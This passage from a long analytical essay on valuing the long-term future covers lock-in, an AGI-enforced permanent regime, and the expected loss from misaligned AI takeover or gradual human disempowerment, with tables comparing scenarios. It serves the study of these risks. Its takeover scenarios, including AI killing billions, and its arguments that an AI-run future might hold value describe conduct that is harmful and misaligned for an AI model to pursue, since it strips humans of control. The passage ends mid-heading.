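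Someone who is unsure which view is right has to combine them. The common-sense utopia was valued earlier at 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, so trusting each view equally gives an average of 0.53. This calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence, which lowers the common-sense utopia's average value well below 0.53.

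### Would people agree on what is good?

A narrow target matters less if people aim at it. Few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether people might aim at a great future in the same way.

One way to reach a mostly-great future is for most people with power to discover what makes the future good and want to act on it. Some readers of early drafts were so confident this would happen that they thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. If they are right, a human lock-in loses little of the future's value as long as the ruler remains free to change course.

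Moorhouse and MacAskill think such widespread agreement is unlikely. People agree about health and wealth today largely because both are useful for almost any goal. Once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it values, a life designed for pleasure may look nothing like a life designed to satisfy preferences. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could become large ones as they reflect more.

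AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but many people might only ask them how to get what they already want. Great wealth might make people more altruistic, since selfish desires usually become less urgent as people satisfy them. But some selfish desires, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself, have no obvious limit. Billionaires already have more than they can easily spend on themselves, and they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

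If objective moral truths exist, they may be so strange that people avoid learning them, or learn them and don't care. If no such truths exist, people who start from different values have little reason to converge on the same ones. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

### Trade between groups

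On the other main route, only a minority has to care about the right things, provided it can bargain with the majority. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think some combination of partial agreement and trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future.

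Trade works badly when both sides want every galaxy for a different purpose, because neither can give up much without losing what it cares about. Threats are another danger. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. If people can prevent such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would produce a mostly-great future on all the kinds of view they consider except the linear ones.

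Trade also requires that power not be too concentrated, since a small ruling group may contain nobody with the right values. Majority rule can block it too, if the majority bans something a minority values greatly. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that trade matters only if some people, but not most, have the right moral views and hold significant power, which it considers a very specific and perhaps unlikely combination.

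MacAskill's own estimate has changed considerably. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. If H is in that range and takeover is still worth 0.04, the loss from takeover could be from 11% to 50%. At 1%, takeover would be an improvement on the default course. These changes rest on philosophical argument alone, without experiments or surveys, and any one of them would greatly change the estimated loss from takeover.

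### Dichotomy

How good surviving futures are would be a much simpler question if nearly all of them were near-best. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the claim that futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one extremely good, and that nothing we do can move the future outside them. Dichotomy would support Maxipok, but they consider three arguments for it and accept none.

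Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to change. Society could then end up almost anywhere between the two clusters of outcomes, depending on what the dictator wanted.

A low upper limit on value would also produce two clusters if almost every surviving civilisation came close to it. But MacAskill and Assadi find it implausible that badness has a limit, since a future full of agony can always get worse by getting bigger. Without a lower limit, futures could range from worthless to unimaginably bad, so they wouldn't form two clusters. A low upper limit with no lower limit would also make humanity's survival look like a terrible gamble. If one star system of happy people nearly reaches the upper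 limit, and agony could fill 10^22 star systems, then survival is bad in expectation if the chance of that much agony is above roughly one in 10^22.

The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are so much better than ordinary good uses that the ordinary ones produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few people seem willing to give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience and a neutral existence for the rest of the decade. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the argument. Their agnosticism is compatible with the expectation in *No Easy Eutopia* that most uses fall far short of the best, because a use worth a tenth as much as the best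 falls far short of it but is still worth a hundred times the argument's threshold of a thousandth.

Even if the best uses are a thousand times better, different groups may control different parts of space. If people who pursue the best uses hold 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% of the best, which lies between the clusters. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of futures will also usually assign substantial probability to values between the clusters.

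Dichotomy would settle much of the disagreement between Ines and Tom, because the mediocre lock-in that caused it couldn't happen. Suppose every future is worth either 0.01 or 0.95, and the chance of a good one is 60% on the default course and 90% under the optimal policy. The default baseline is then worth 0.57 and the optimal one 0.86. A bad future would lose 98% of the first and 99% of the second, so it is an existential catastrophe on either baseline.

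The two baselines could still give different losses for an event that changes only the chance of a good future. If an event lowers that chance from 60% to 40%, the loss is 33% measured against the default course and 55% measured against the optimal policy.

Dichotomy also conflicts with an estimate of 10% for Flourishing, because it implies that a future in which humanity survives would be near-best. Someone who accepted Dichotomy and still thought the future was worth 0.08 overall would have to believe that humanity has only about an 8% chance of surviving, in MacAskill's sense, and that nearly all the room for improvement lies in raising that chance.

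### Objections to scoring against the best feasible future

Moorhouse himself sees a "missing mood" in this way of scoring the future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he points out that a future worth only 10^−5 of the best feasible one could be vastly better than the world today, even though it sounds barren. Its joy, freedom and discoveries would be just as real even if something far better had been possible.

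The choice of unit can distort comparisons as well as moods. Suppose we learn that the best feasible future is ten times better than we thought, and nothing else changes. Every value in the worked example falls to a tenth. The default course is now worth 0.033 and takeover 0.004, so takeover is still an 88% loss from the default course. But measured against the best feasible future, the well-governed future goes from a 20% loss (0.80) to a 92% loss (0.08), and would count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

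Low scores for human-controlled futures reduce the value lost to AI takeover only if the reasons for those scores apply more to humans than to AI systems. A dictator's cruelty might be such a reason, but the number of galaxies isn't, because an AI system that stayed in one star system would waste them too.

A reader in the same discussion doubts that a narrow target is useful at all. *Convergence and Compromise* compares reaching a great future to sailing to a remote island. The reader would rather think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards the better ones. The reader thinks people who steer for the island will probably miss it and may neglect improvements they could have made on the way.

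MacAskill's practical advice is similar. In *Better Futures*, he recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open. He also thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. If so, we can hardly be confident that a given future is worth 5% as much as those futures rather than 10%. It is easier to compare two futures that we can describe, such as a free society and a permanent dictatorship.

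## Counting lock-in

The worked example values the mediocre human lock-in at 0.20, which assumes that the lock-in lasts as long as the future itself. A real regime might fall, and something much better might replace it. The value of a lock-in therefore depends on how good things are while it lasts, how likely it is to end, and how much value people can recover if it does.

### A regime that can end

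Suppose the future lasts 1,000 centuries. A regime produces value at a rate of 0.20 while it holds power, and its successor produces 0.80 from then on. At the end of every century the regime has the same chance, h, of falling. It lasts for an expected

(1 − (1 − h)^1000) ÷ h

centuries, and the average value of the whole period is 0.80 minus 0.60 times the share of the period that the regime occupies. If h is 1%, the regime lasts about 100 centuries, a tenth of the total, so the average is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74. If h is 0.01%, it lasts about 952 centuries and the average is only 0.23.

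| Chance of ending per century | Expected centuries in power | Average value | Against the default course (0.33) | Against the optimal policy (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.74 | Gain of 124% | Gain of 6% |
| 0.1% | 632 | 0.42 | Gain of 27% | Loss of 40% |
| 0.01% | 952 | 0.229 | Loss of 31% | Loss of 67% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.20 | Loss of 39% | Loss of 71% |

In this example, a bad regime can improve on the default course because its successor is certain to govern well, while the default course has only a 30% chance of good government. If the regime's fall instead returned people to an average of 0.33, a regime with a 1% chance of ending would cause a loss of 4%.

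If we can't tell whether h is 1% or 0.01%, the correct method is to average the two results, 0.74 and 0.23, which gives about 0.48. Using the midpoint of the two rates instead gives an average value of 0.68, which greatly understates the harm from a modest chance that the regime is very durable.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that preventing a lock-in achieves little if the free society that results will probably fall into the same lock-in later. Suppose a free society produces 0.80 but has a 1% chance per century of falling permanently under a regime that produces 0.20. By the same arithmetic, it averages only 0.26, so a permanent lock-in today would lower that average by only 0.06.

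### How AI could make a regime last

No government has lasted 100 centuries, so a regime that could expect to last 952 needs some explanation. Much of it comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, whose argument MacAskill restates and extends in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Imagine that after AGI arrives, one government, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It could take four steps:

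1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement, either by letting it govern or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the systems in daily use, which change as they learn, still have the right goals.

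MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Rival countries could make a permanent treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to verify their goals.

The outcome depends mostly on the first step, giving the AGI the goal its developers intended. If they fail, the copies and checks will preserve the wrong goal just as reliably, and the result may be an AI takeover instead of a human lock-in.

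MacAskill also describes several mechanisms that work without a constitution. Each removes something that has changed societies in the past.

| What has changed societies so far | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Medicine that stops ageing, or digital copies of the ruler |
| Children don't fully share their parents' values | Choosing the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children |
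| People change their minds | Self-modification that makes a belief or loyalty unshakeable |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | Technological maturity, when almost nothing is left to discover |
| Leaders make mistakes, or droughts and diseases strike | Much better forecasting and planning |
| Rivals compete and conquer | A single dominant power, or conditions that favour defence over attack |

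Unlike most fictional dystopias, a regime that chose its subjects' preferences would have their sincere admiration and no need to watch them. Democracies could make the same mistake by designing their descendants to share their morality. If moral progress depends on new people growing up with fresh views, that progress would then stop.

These mechanisms needn't all be ready when a regime takes power. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods. It would have a 23% chance of surviving the first fourteen, which together last more than 160,000 years because each is twice as long as the one before. A government with a 10% chance of losing power every decade would have only a 0.5% chance of lasting 500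 years. If the first government also halved its risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have an 81% chance of never losing power.

### Whether early effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything done now could shape the distant future so reliably. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody is justified in believing that a present action will have a non-negligible good effect more than a billion years from now. He thinks stories about such effects are easy to invent and impossible to check.

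One of Schwitzgebel's examples makes a case for nuclear war. Suppose a war now has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, but would frighten any survivors into lowering extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He argues that this case is about as well supported as the usual case for reducing existential risk, though he doesn't recommend the war. He also argues that even if we could guess which actions help, the chance of a good effect would become negligible as uncertainties compound over time.

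Forethought replies that a turbulent past doesn't imply a turbulent future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Death, rebellion, invention and conquest have kept societies changing, and AI could weaken all of them within a few decades. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, and that most of this reduction will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

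He also questions the common view that extinction is the only event whose effects are sure to last. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. Someone who thinks those civilisations would be about as good as ours might value preventing extinction 75% less than before. Some of the value lost to extinction might therefore be recovered too, although the zero of the scale used here assumes that no morally valuable successor appears.

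A billion years is 10 million centuries. By the duration formula, a regime with a 0.01% chance of falling per century would last for about a thousandth of that time, so its effects would wash out. The same is true of any constant chance of falling, however small, if the future is long enough. The reply to Schwitzgebel's objection therefore has to establish that escape velocity, or something like it, makes the chance shrink over time. Otherwise the objection succeeds against very long futures.

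The evidence that the chance would shrink is still an argument about technologies that don't exist. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. In Tarsney's mathematical models, trying to make a lasting difference usually does better than helping people in the near term, but on some plausible assumptions only because of minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits.

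### Dividing up space

The duration example assumes that value builds up evenly and that a successor can fix everything the regime did wrong. An early division of space could make both assumptions false.

Suppose 90% of the future's value depends on other star systems, and the regime hands them all out in its first century to owners who run them at 0.20 forever. When the regime falls, its successor can improve only the remaining 10%. With a 1% chance of falling per century, the average is now 0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 0.20, or about 0.25, instead of 0.74. With a 0.01% chance, it is 0.20. The regime's durability now hardly matters, because the owners keep the star systems after it falls.

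Forethought gives reasons to think that groups allocated star systems could keep them. An attacker would have to cross many light years in full view of the defender, and would know only where its targets had been years earlier. The defender could surround its star system with dust, which would devastate anything travelling near the speed of light. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack. He also estimates that launching small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours, so the division could happen early. If an auction decided who owned what, the richest groups of the time could end up with nearly everything.

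He adds that fixed ownership isn't a lock-in by itself, because ideas can spread between star systems that nobody can conquer. Owners could also trade. So holding the owners in the example at 0.20 forever assumes that nobody ever persuades them to do better.

Settlement also changes when value arrives. In one of Tarsney's models, the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time as people reach more of the universe, so most of the value comes late. If a successor inherits everything, a regime with a 1% chance of falling per century spoils only about 0.2% of the value, compared with 10% when value builds up evenly. If the first owners keep whatever they claim, the late value is committed before the regime falls.

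### Permanence as part of the definition

A regime that will probably last 952 centuries out of 1,000 isn't strictly permanent, so it matters whether an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Greaves suggests requiring permanence to exclude a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", in which a sadist's victims all live in this century. She treats the requirement as optional because it makes the definition more informative about realistic dangers but also narrower and more complicated.

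In a footnote she distinguishes two meanings of "permanent". In the first sense, we always measure from the original date. The loss is permanent because it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large part of the value of the future as it stood in the 2020s. In the second sense, we ask at each later date whether a large part of the future from then on has been lost. The loss isn't permanent in this sense, because that is no longer true after 2200.

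Neither meaning of "permanent" works well for lock-in. Under the first, every loss is permanent, because a past loss remains a past loss. The second excludes too much. If a regime holds power for 999 centuries and falls just before the last one, the final century is as good as it would have been anyway, so the loss doesn't count as permanent, even though the average value of the whole period is only 0.2006. Reporting the expected loss, without requiring permanence, handles both long and short regimes correctly. Only cases like the sadist's then need a separate rule, and Greaves herself calls that case unrealistic.

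### Degree or threshold

Lock-in has no natural threshold either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Forethought considers this the best definition available but observes that nothing determines how much uncertainty is "notable".

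MacAskill accepts the vagueness because two more precise definitions would each exclude relevant cases. Defining lock-in as a state that nobody could leave would exclude rulers who could change course at any time but never will. Defining it as a state that persists would exclude societies that keep changing along a path that one event largely determined. For example, if the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence, its system of government might change beyond recognition, but which country won might still affect the value of the distant future.

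A threshold would also require precision that nobody has. The regime in the duration example causes a loss of 53%, measured against the optimal policy, if its chance of falling is 0.05% per century, and 47% if the chance is 0.07%. With a 50% threshold, only the first loss counts as an existential catastrophe. No historian or engineer could tell those two regimes apart, so it is better to report the loss and the assumed chance of falling. Thresholds are more useful in law. A treaty could forbid any commitment lasting more than thirty years, and people could check whether a government had complied.

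### When a lock-in is a gain

*AGI and Lock-in* requires only that uncertainty shrink, so its definition covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose one event settles which of the four outcomes in the worked example will happen. Compared with the default course, the well-governed future is a gain of 0.47, while the mediocre lock-in, AI takeover and extinction are losses of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.33. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes add up to zero. Ines therefore has reason to fear some of the ways the future could be settled, but not the mere fact of its being settled.

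Whether a lock-in is a gain can depend on the baseline. For example, a permanent treaty might guarantee a future worth 0.80. Without it, the future would have a 60% chance of being worth 0.95 and a 40% chance of being worth 0.30, for an expected value of 0.69. The treaty would raise expected value by 16%. But it would also rule out the best future still possible, the one worth 0.95, and would count as a 16% loss against that baseline.

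Greaves notes a further asymmetry in how people talk about gains and losses. Suppose that signing the treaty would greatly raise expected value and that never signing it would greatly lower it. Making a signature more likely then both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. But only the signing is an event, so someone who counts only events could call it an existential eucatastrophe, yet record no catastrophe if the treaty were never signed.

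People also disagree about which lock-ins are good. MacAskill suggests that if the United States reaches superintelligence first, and AGI-run institutions then preserve the liberal values in its Constitution, the founders who wrote those values into it may have shaped the distant future. The founders would have seen that as a gain, but a committed opponent of liberalism would see it as a disaster.

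### When the loss happens

That example also shows that the decisive choice may come long before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. Suppose a world government takes power in an emergency. It has a 60% chance of entrenching itself permanently, which would leave a future worth 0.20. Otherwise, expected value returns to 0.33. Expected value therefore falls from 0.33 to 0.252 when the government takes power, a loss of 0.078, and by another 0.052 if its rule later becomes permanent.

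The two losses add up to 0.13, the total value lost to the mediocre lock-in. Most of that loss comes at the start, when the government still looks temporary. Attributing the full 0.13 to both the emergency and the final step would count the same loss twice.

Other baselines put the loss at different times. If potential means what people could achieve by acting as well as possible, the emergency government destroys little of it until they can no longer dissolve the government. If nobody in the emergency had reason to suspect that the government would entrench itself, then on the evidential probabilities Greaves prefers there was no large loss at the start, although the objective chance of a good future may already have fallen sharply. Finding out later would only reveal the damage, as in her "Secret lock-in" case.

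### Keeping options open

If early choices can lock in the future and nobody knows which future is best, one response is to avoid locking anything in yet. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) develops MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a stage from which society could reach a near-best future without needing to know beforehand what it looks like. He gives the analogy of a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will help.

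MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias have tended to appal later generations. Others prefer to solve urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill thinks this isn't enough when many huge problems arrive together, because it can't settle, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. He would instead build up things that help a society whatever its goals, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he suggests that short periods of reflection could grow into longer ones, much as short periods of entrenchment can.

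His provisional list of features includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making the arrangements that do so stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims are in tension. A rule that stops anyone from seizing permanent power has to be hard to repeal, and its enforcer needs enough strength to defeat every challenger, the same strength a would-be dictator needs. Viatopia therefore involves locking in some procedures to leave values and outcomes open.

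Keeping options open is also risky, because some of them are bad. As MacAskill acknowledges, declining to lock in your values can look morally reckless if a fascist regime might take over later. Suppose a decent society could make itself permanent now, at a value of 0.60, or spend ten centuries reflecting and then settle on a future worth 0.90. In each of those centuries there is some chance that a group seizes power and locks in a future worth 0.20. The ten centuries are too short for the value realized during them to affect the total much.

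| Chance of a seizure per century | Expected value of waiting | Expected value of locking in now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Waiting is better if the chance of a seizure is below about 5.4% per century. That limit depends on how much people would learn. If ten centuries of reflection raised the value of the final choice only from 0.60 to 0.65, even a 1% chance of a seizure per century would cancel nearly all the benefit of waiting. The case for keeping options open is therefore weakest for people who doubt that reflection would bring anyone closer to the truth about what is good, or who think they already know it.

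## Counting AI takeover

The worked example gives AI takeover a value of 0.04, which many writers would round down to zero. Forethought's *Better Futures* treats both misaligned AI takeover and human extinction as futures of roughly zero value. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people who expect superintelligent AI commonly think that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

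Setting the value of AI takeover at zero is an estimate of what AI systems would do with the future, so it needs to be justified. The table below varies that value and keeps the other outcomes in the worked example fixed.

| Value of the AI-run future | Default course | Effect if takeover happens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.295 | Loss of 134% |
| 0 | 0.32 | Loss of 100% |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | Loss of 88% |
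| 0.20 | 0.37 | Loss of 46% |
| 0.50 | 0.445 | Gain of 12% |

At the 50% threshold, takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the AI-run future is worth less than about 0.18. If that future is worth more than about 0.43, it is better than the average of the futures it replaces.

### Why the value might be close to zero

The best-known defence of a very low value is *Value is Fragile* (2009), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including the standards people use to improve their morality. Human values have many parts, and he thinks losing a single one can sometimes ruin everything.

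Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care what they are about, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. He also considers a system that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, though he isn't sure such a system is possible.

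Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Most possible minds that maximise something would explore for a while, then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found. The human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution. An AI without that wish wouldn't notice anything missing, because it would judge its goals by those same goals.

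The argument is strongest for a single system that pursues one fixed goal without opposition. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay object that competing powers could not optimise the universe so ruthlessly, and that a process that allows corrections is much less fragile than one that has to be right the first time. AI systems also now learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they are unlikely to lack the concept of boredom. This only partly answers the argument, because a system can understand what people value without valuing it.

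In *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far From Sufficient*, Soares (2022) ranks four possible controllers of the future from best to worst: humans with aligned superintelligence, humans without superintelligence, a randomly chosen alien species that has solved its own alignment problem, and misaligned AI. He expects a drastic loss at each step down, though he is less sure that humans would do better than aliens. He expects AI built with anything like current techniques to turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland".

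He also gives rough odds for how well humans would do if they never built superintelligence and no aliens interfered. Converted into percentages, they are:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Less again, but at least as good as filling space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
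| Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe | 14% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1% |

Soares presents these as off-the-cuff guesses that he might revise after a few more minutes' thought. They still show that he is pessimistic about AI and unusually optimistic about people, and both views increase his estimate of the loss from takeover. A reader who shares his view of AI but accepts MacAskill's estimate of less than 10% for surviving futures would estimate a much smaller loss.

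Part of his case is that AI systems may have no experiences. To show that achieving goals doesn't require consciousness, he describes a time machine that produces a random series of actions and checks the result. If the universe doesn't end up full of paperclips, the machine resets time and tries another series. From the outside, it would seem to plan brilliantly and defend itself against every enemy, although it never thinks. Nobody can build such a machine, and the example doesn't show whether real AI systems would be conscious, but it does remove one reason for assuming that they must be.

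Soares expects aliens to do better than misaligned AI mainly because evolution shaped their minds as it shaped ours, so they are more likely to share some of our values. But shared values make both better and worse outcomes possible, because a species that cares about conscious experience might fill space with joy or with cruelty. A system that doesn't care about it probably wouldn't aim for either. Soares gives the worst physically possible outcomes a probability below 0.5% under all four controllers, which supports valuing takeover near zero rather than far below it.

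### Why it might be higher

Greaves thinks replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe. In her view, humans are special among the species on Earth because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to increase their numbers, raise their standard of living and perhaps settle space. Successors with both properties could produce the same kind of value.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up the same problem in the post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later forum post, quotes his remark that many people feel strongly that we should be happy for our AI descendants. Christiano didn't share this feeling, which he thought came from comparing AI systems to our children, when we could just as well compare them to the corporations we create. But he thought some unaligned systems might be good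 successors. He called a system aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, and a system that doesn't could still have admirable goals.

Some readers find this use of "unaligned" misleading. If we would rather hand the universe to a particular AI than accept a 10% risk of extinction, we must already think its values are fairly close to ours, and these readers would call that AI aligned. This disagreement over terminology affects the estimated value of an AI takeover. If "AI takeover" covers every system that disobeys its operators, the average includes systems with admirable values, but if it covers only systems with bad values, the low figure is partly true by definition.

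*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the near-zero view often rests on a stereotype, the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People assume that without extraordinary alignment efforts, an AI's preferences would be random or alien. The post relies partly on an informal Twitter poll, which may show how people picture unaligned AI but can't show whether that picture is accurate.

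Doubts about AI consciousness don't by themselves justify a value near zero. Suppose an AI-run future would be worth 0.30 if the systems had experiences and nothing if they didn't. With a 70% chance that they have experiences, the expected value is 0.21, slightly more than the mediocre human lock-in. To justify a value of 0.04, we need some further reason to think the systems would use the future badly.

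Supporters of a higher value also point out that most people don't try to do as much good as possible with their money, so AI systems could match humans without being exceptionally altruistic. A critic in the discussion of the same post replies that the economy's need for workers probably won't be the reason most future beings exist, so the value of the future would depend more on what its owners choose to create. The critic also expects people who reflect deeply to become more altruistic, but doesn't think these points make a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable than people.

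Takeover could also be worse than extinction even if the AI systems do nothing terrible, because they would keep out any aliens who might settle the space after us. If there is a 50% chance that aliens would come and their future has a value of 0.20, extinction would leave an expected value of 0.10, while an AI that occupied the same space would leave 0.04. Soares argues that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away, so even friendly ones would leave a lot of space to whoever controls the future from Earth.

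### Harm to the living and loss of the future

An AI takeover could be terrible for people alive at the time but do little harm to the distant future, or the reverse. The loss formula measures only harm to the distant future.

Suppose AI systems take control of nearly everything outside the Earth, while everyone alive leads a long, rich and happy life. Love, justice and honour still exist among people, and most would say that life is better than it was in our time. But people no longer have any say over the rest of the universe. On the total view, this future could lose over 99% of its potential value if the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with the resources they control.

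*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a way to reach such a state without any sudden seizure of power. As AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and government, people lose the influence they have through voting and consumer choice, as well as the less visible influence they have because institutions need their work. AI might still make them richer in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks towards zero.

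A slow loss of control can even be legal. AI systems might gain rights, compete peacefully and respect people's homes and savings, yet end up owning most of the world because they work better and cost less. By one test, people have lost control if the AI systems could easily kill or torture them. People who had lost control in this sense might still live well, but only as long as the systems left them alone.

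Now suppose that AI systems take over violently, killing billions of people, then leave the survivors one trillionth of all reachable resources, perhaps out of a slight concern for human welfare. Of the 10^22 reachable star systems, the survivors get 10 billion. At a hundred billion people per system, that is enough for 10^21 people at a time, more than a hundred billion times today's population.

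On a view that is linear in resources, the survivors' share is too small to matter, and nearly all the value depends on what the AI systems do with the rest. But on two of the bounded views described earlier, a common-sense utopia around a single star is worth 0.8, so the survivors could build a future worth at least that much, provided the AI systems didn't fill the rest of space with suffering. The long-run future might then be no less valuable than on the default course, even though the takeover began with the worst mass killing in history.

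| What happens | People alive at the time | Long-run value on a linear view |
|---|---|---|
| People live comfortably without control | Most live very well | Over 99% lost if AI wastes its share |
| AI kills billions and leaves the rest a tiny share | Most die | Nearly all lost if AI wastes its share |
| AI kills everyone, then creates flourishing successors | All die | Possibly little lost |
| People willingly hand over to flourishing successors | Most live well | Possibly little lost |

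In the last row, people chose their successors, so it isn't an AI takeover. It has the same long-run value as the row above it, though only one of them involves killing everyone. A person who cares only about existing people would rank the rows by the middle column, much as Bostrom did when he asked when those people should want superintelligence. Anyone who cares about both columns needs to report them separately, because a single loss fraction doesn't show the deaths.

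### How much AI would control

Some researchers estimate how much of the world AI would control instead of how valuable an AI-run future would be. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimates the share of resources otherwise available to humans that superhuman AI would end up controlling. His estimates run from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26% depending on how he combines the evidence. His estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%.

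He collects reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. For each class, he calculates how often something comparable to extinction or takeover happened. He replaces values of exactly 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value, gives less weight to cases he finds less informative, and averages the results. His figures for control over fifty years include the following.

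| Reference class | What he measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species' resources it captures | Almost 0% to 50% | 6% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources they control | 4.7% to 50% | 20% |
| Major inventions | Chance that one transforms society | 1.3% to 17.8% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | Forecast share of the economy | 34.3% to 69.3% | 30.5% |

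For inventions, he uses a standard formula that keeps small samples from producing probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If k out of n inventions transformed society, the estimated chance for the next one is (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1). If one out of ten did, the estimate is 1.5 ÷ 11, or about 14%.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and offers the figures as starting points to adjust. The average in the last row is below the bottom of its range, which is impossible for a weighted average, so those figures need checking. The classes also measure different things, since a 14% chance that an invention transforms everything isn't the same as certain control of 14% of resources. The result also depends on which class seems most relevant. People who think mainly of what humans did to other animals will worry more than people who think of earlier machines.

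AI control doesn't necessarily reduce the future's value. He notes that takeover in his sense could even increase human potential, so he expects the true extent of existential risk to fall between his figures for extinction and for control. To calculate the loss from AI control, we have to know what AI systems would do with their share of resources and what people would have done with it. Suppose AI permanently controls 20% of resources and produces value there at a rate of 0.04, while people would have averaged 0.46. If value is linear in resources, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.04, or about 0.38, a loss of 18%. If the AI systems used their share as well as people would have, nothing would be lost.

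### If people seize power instead

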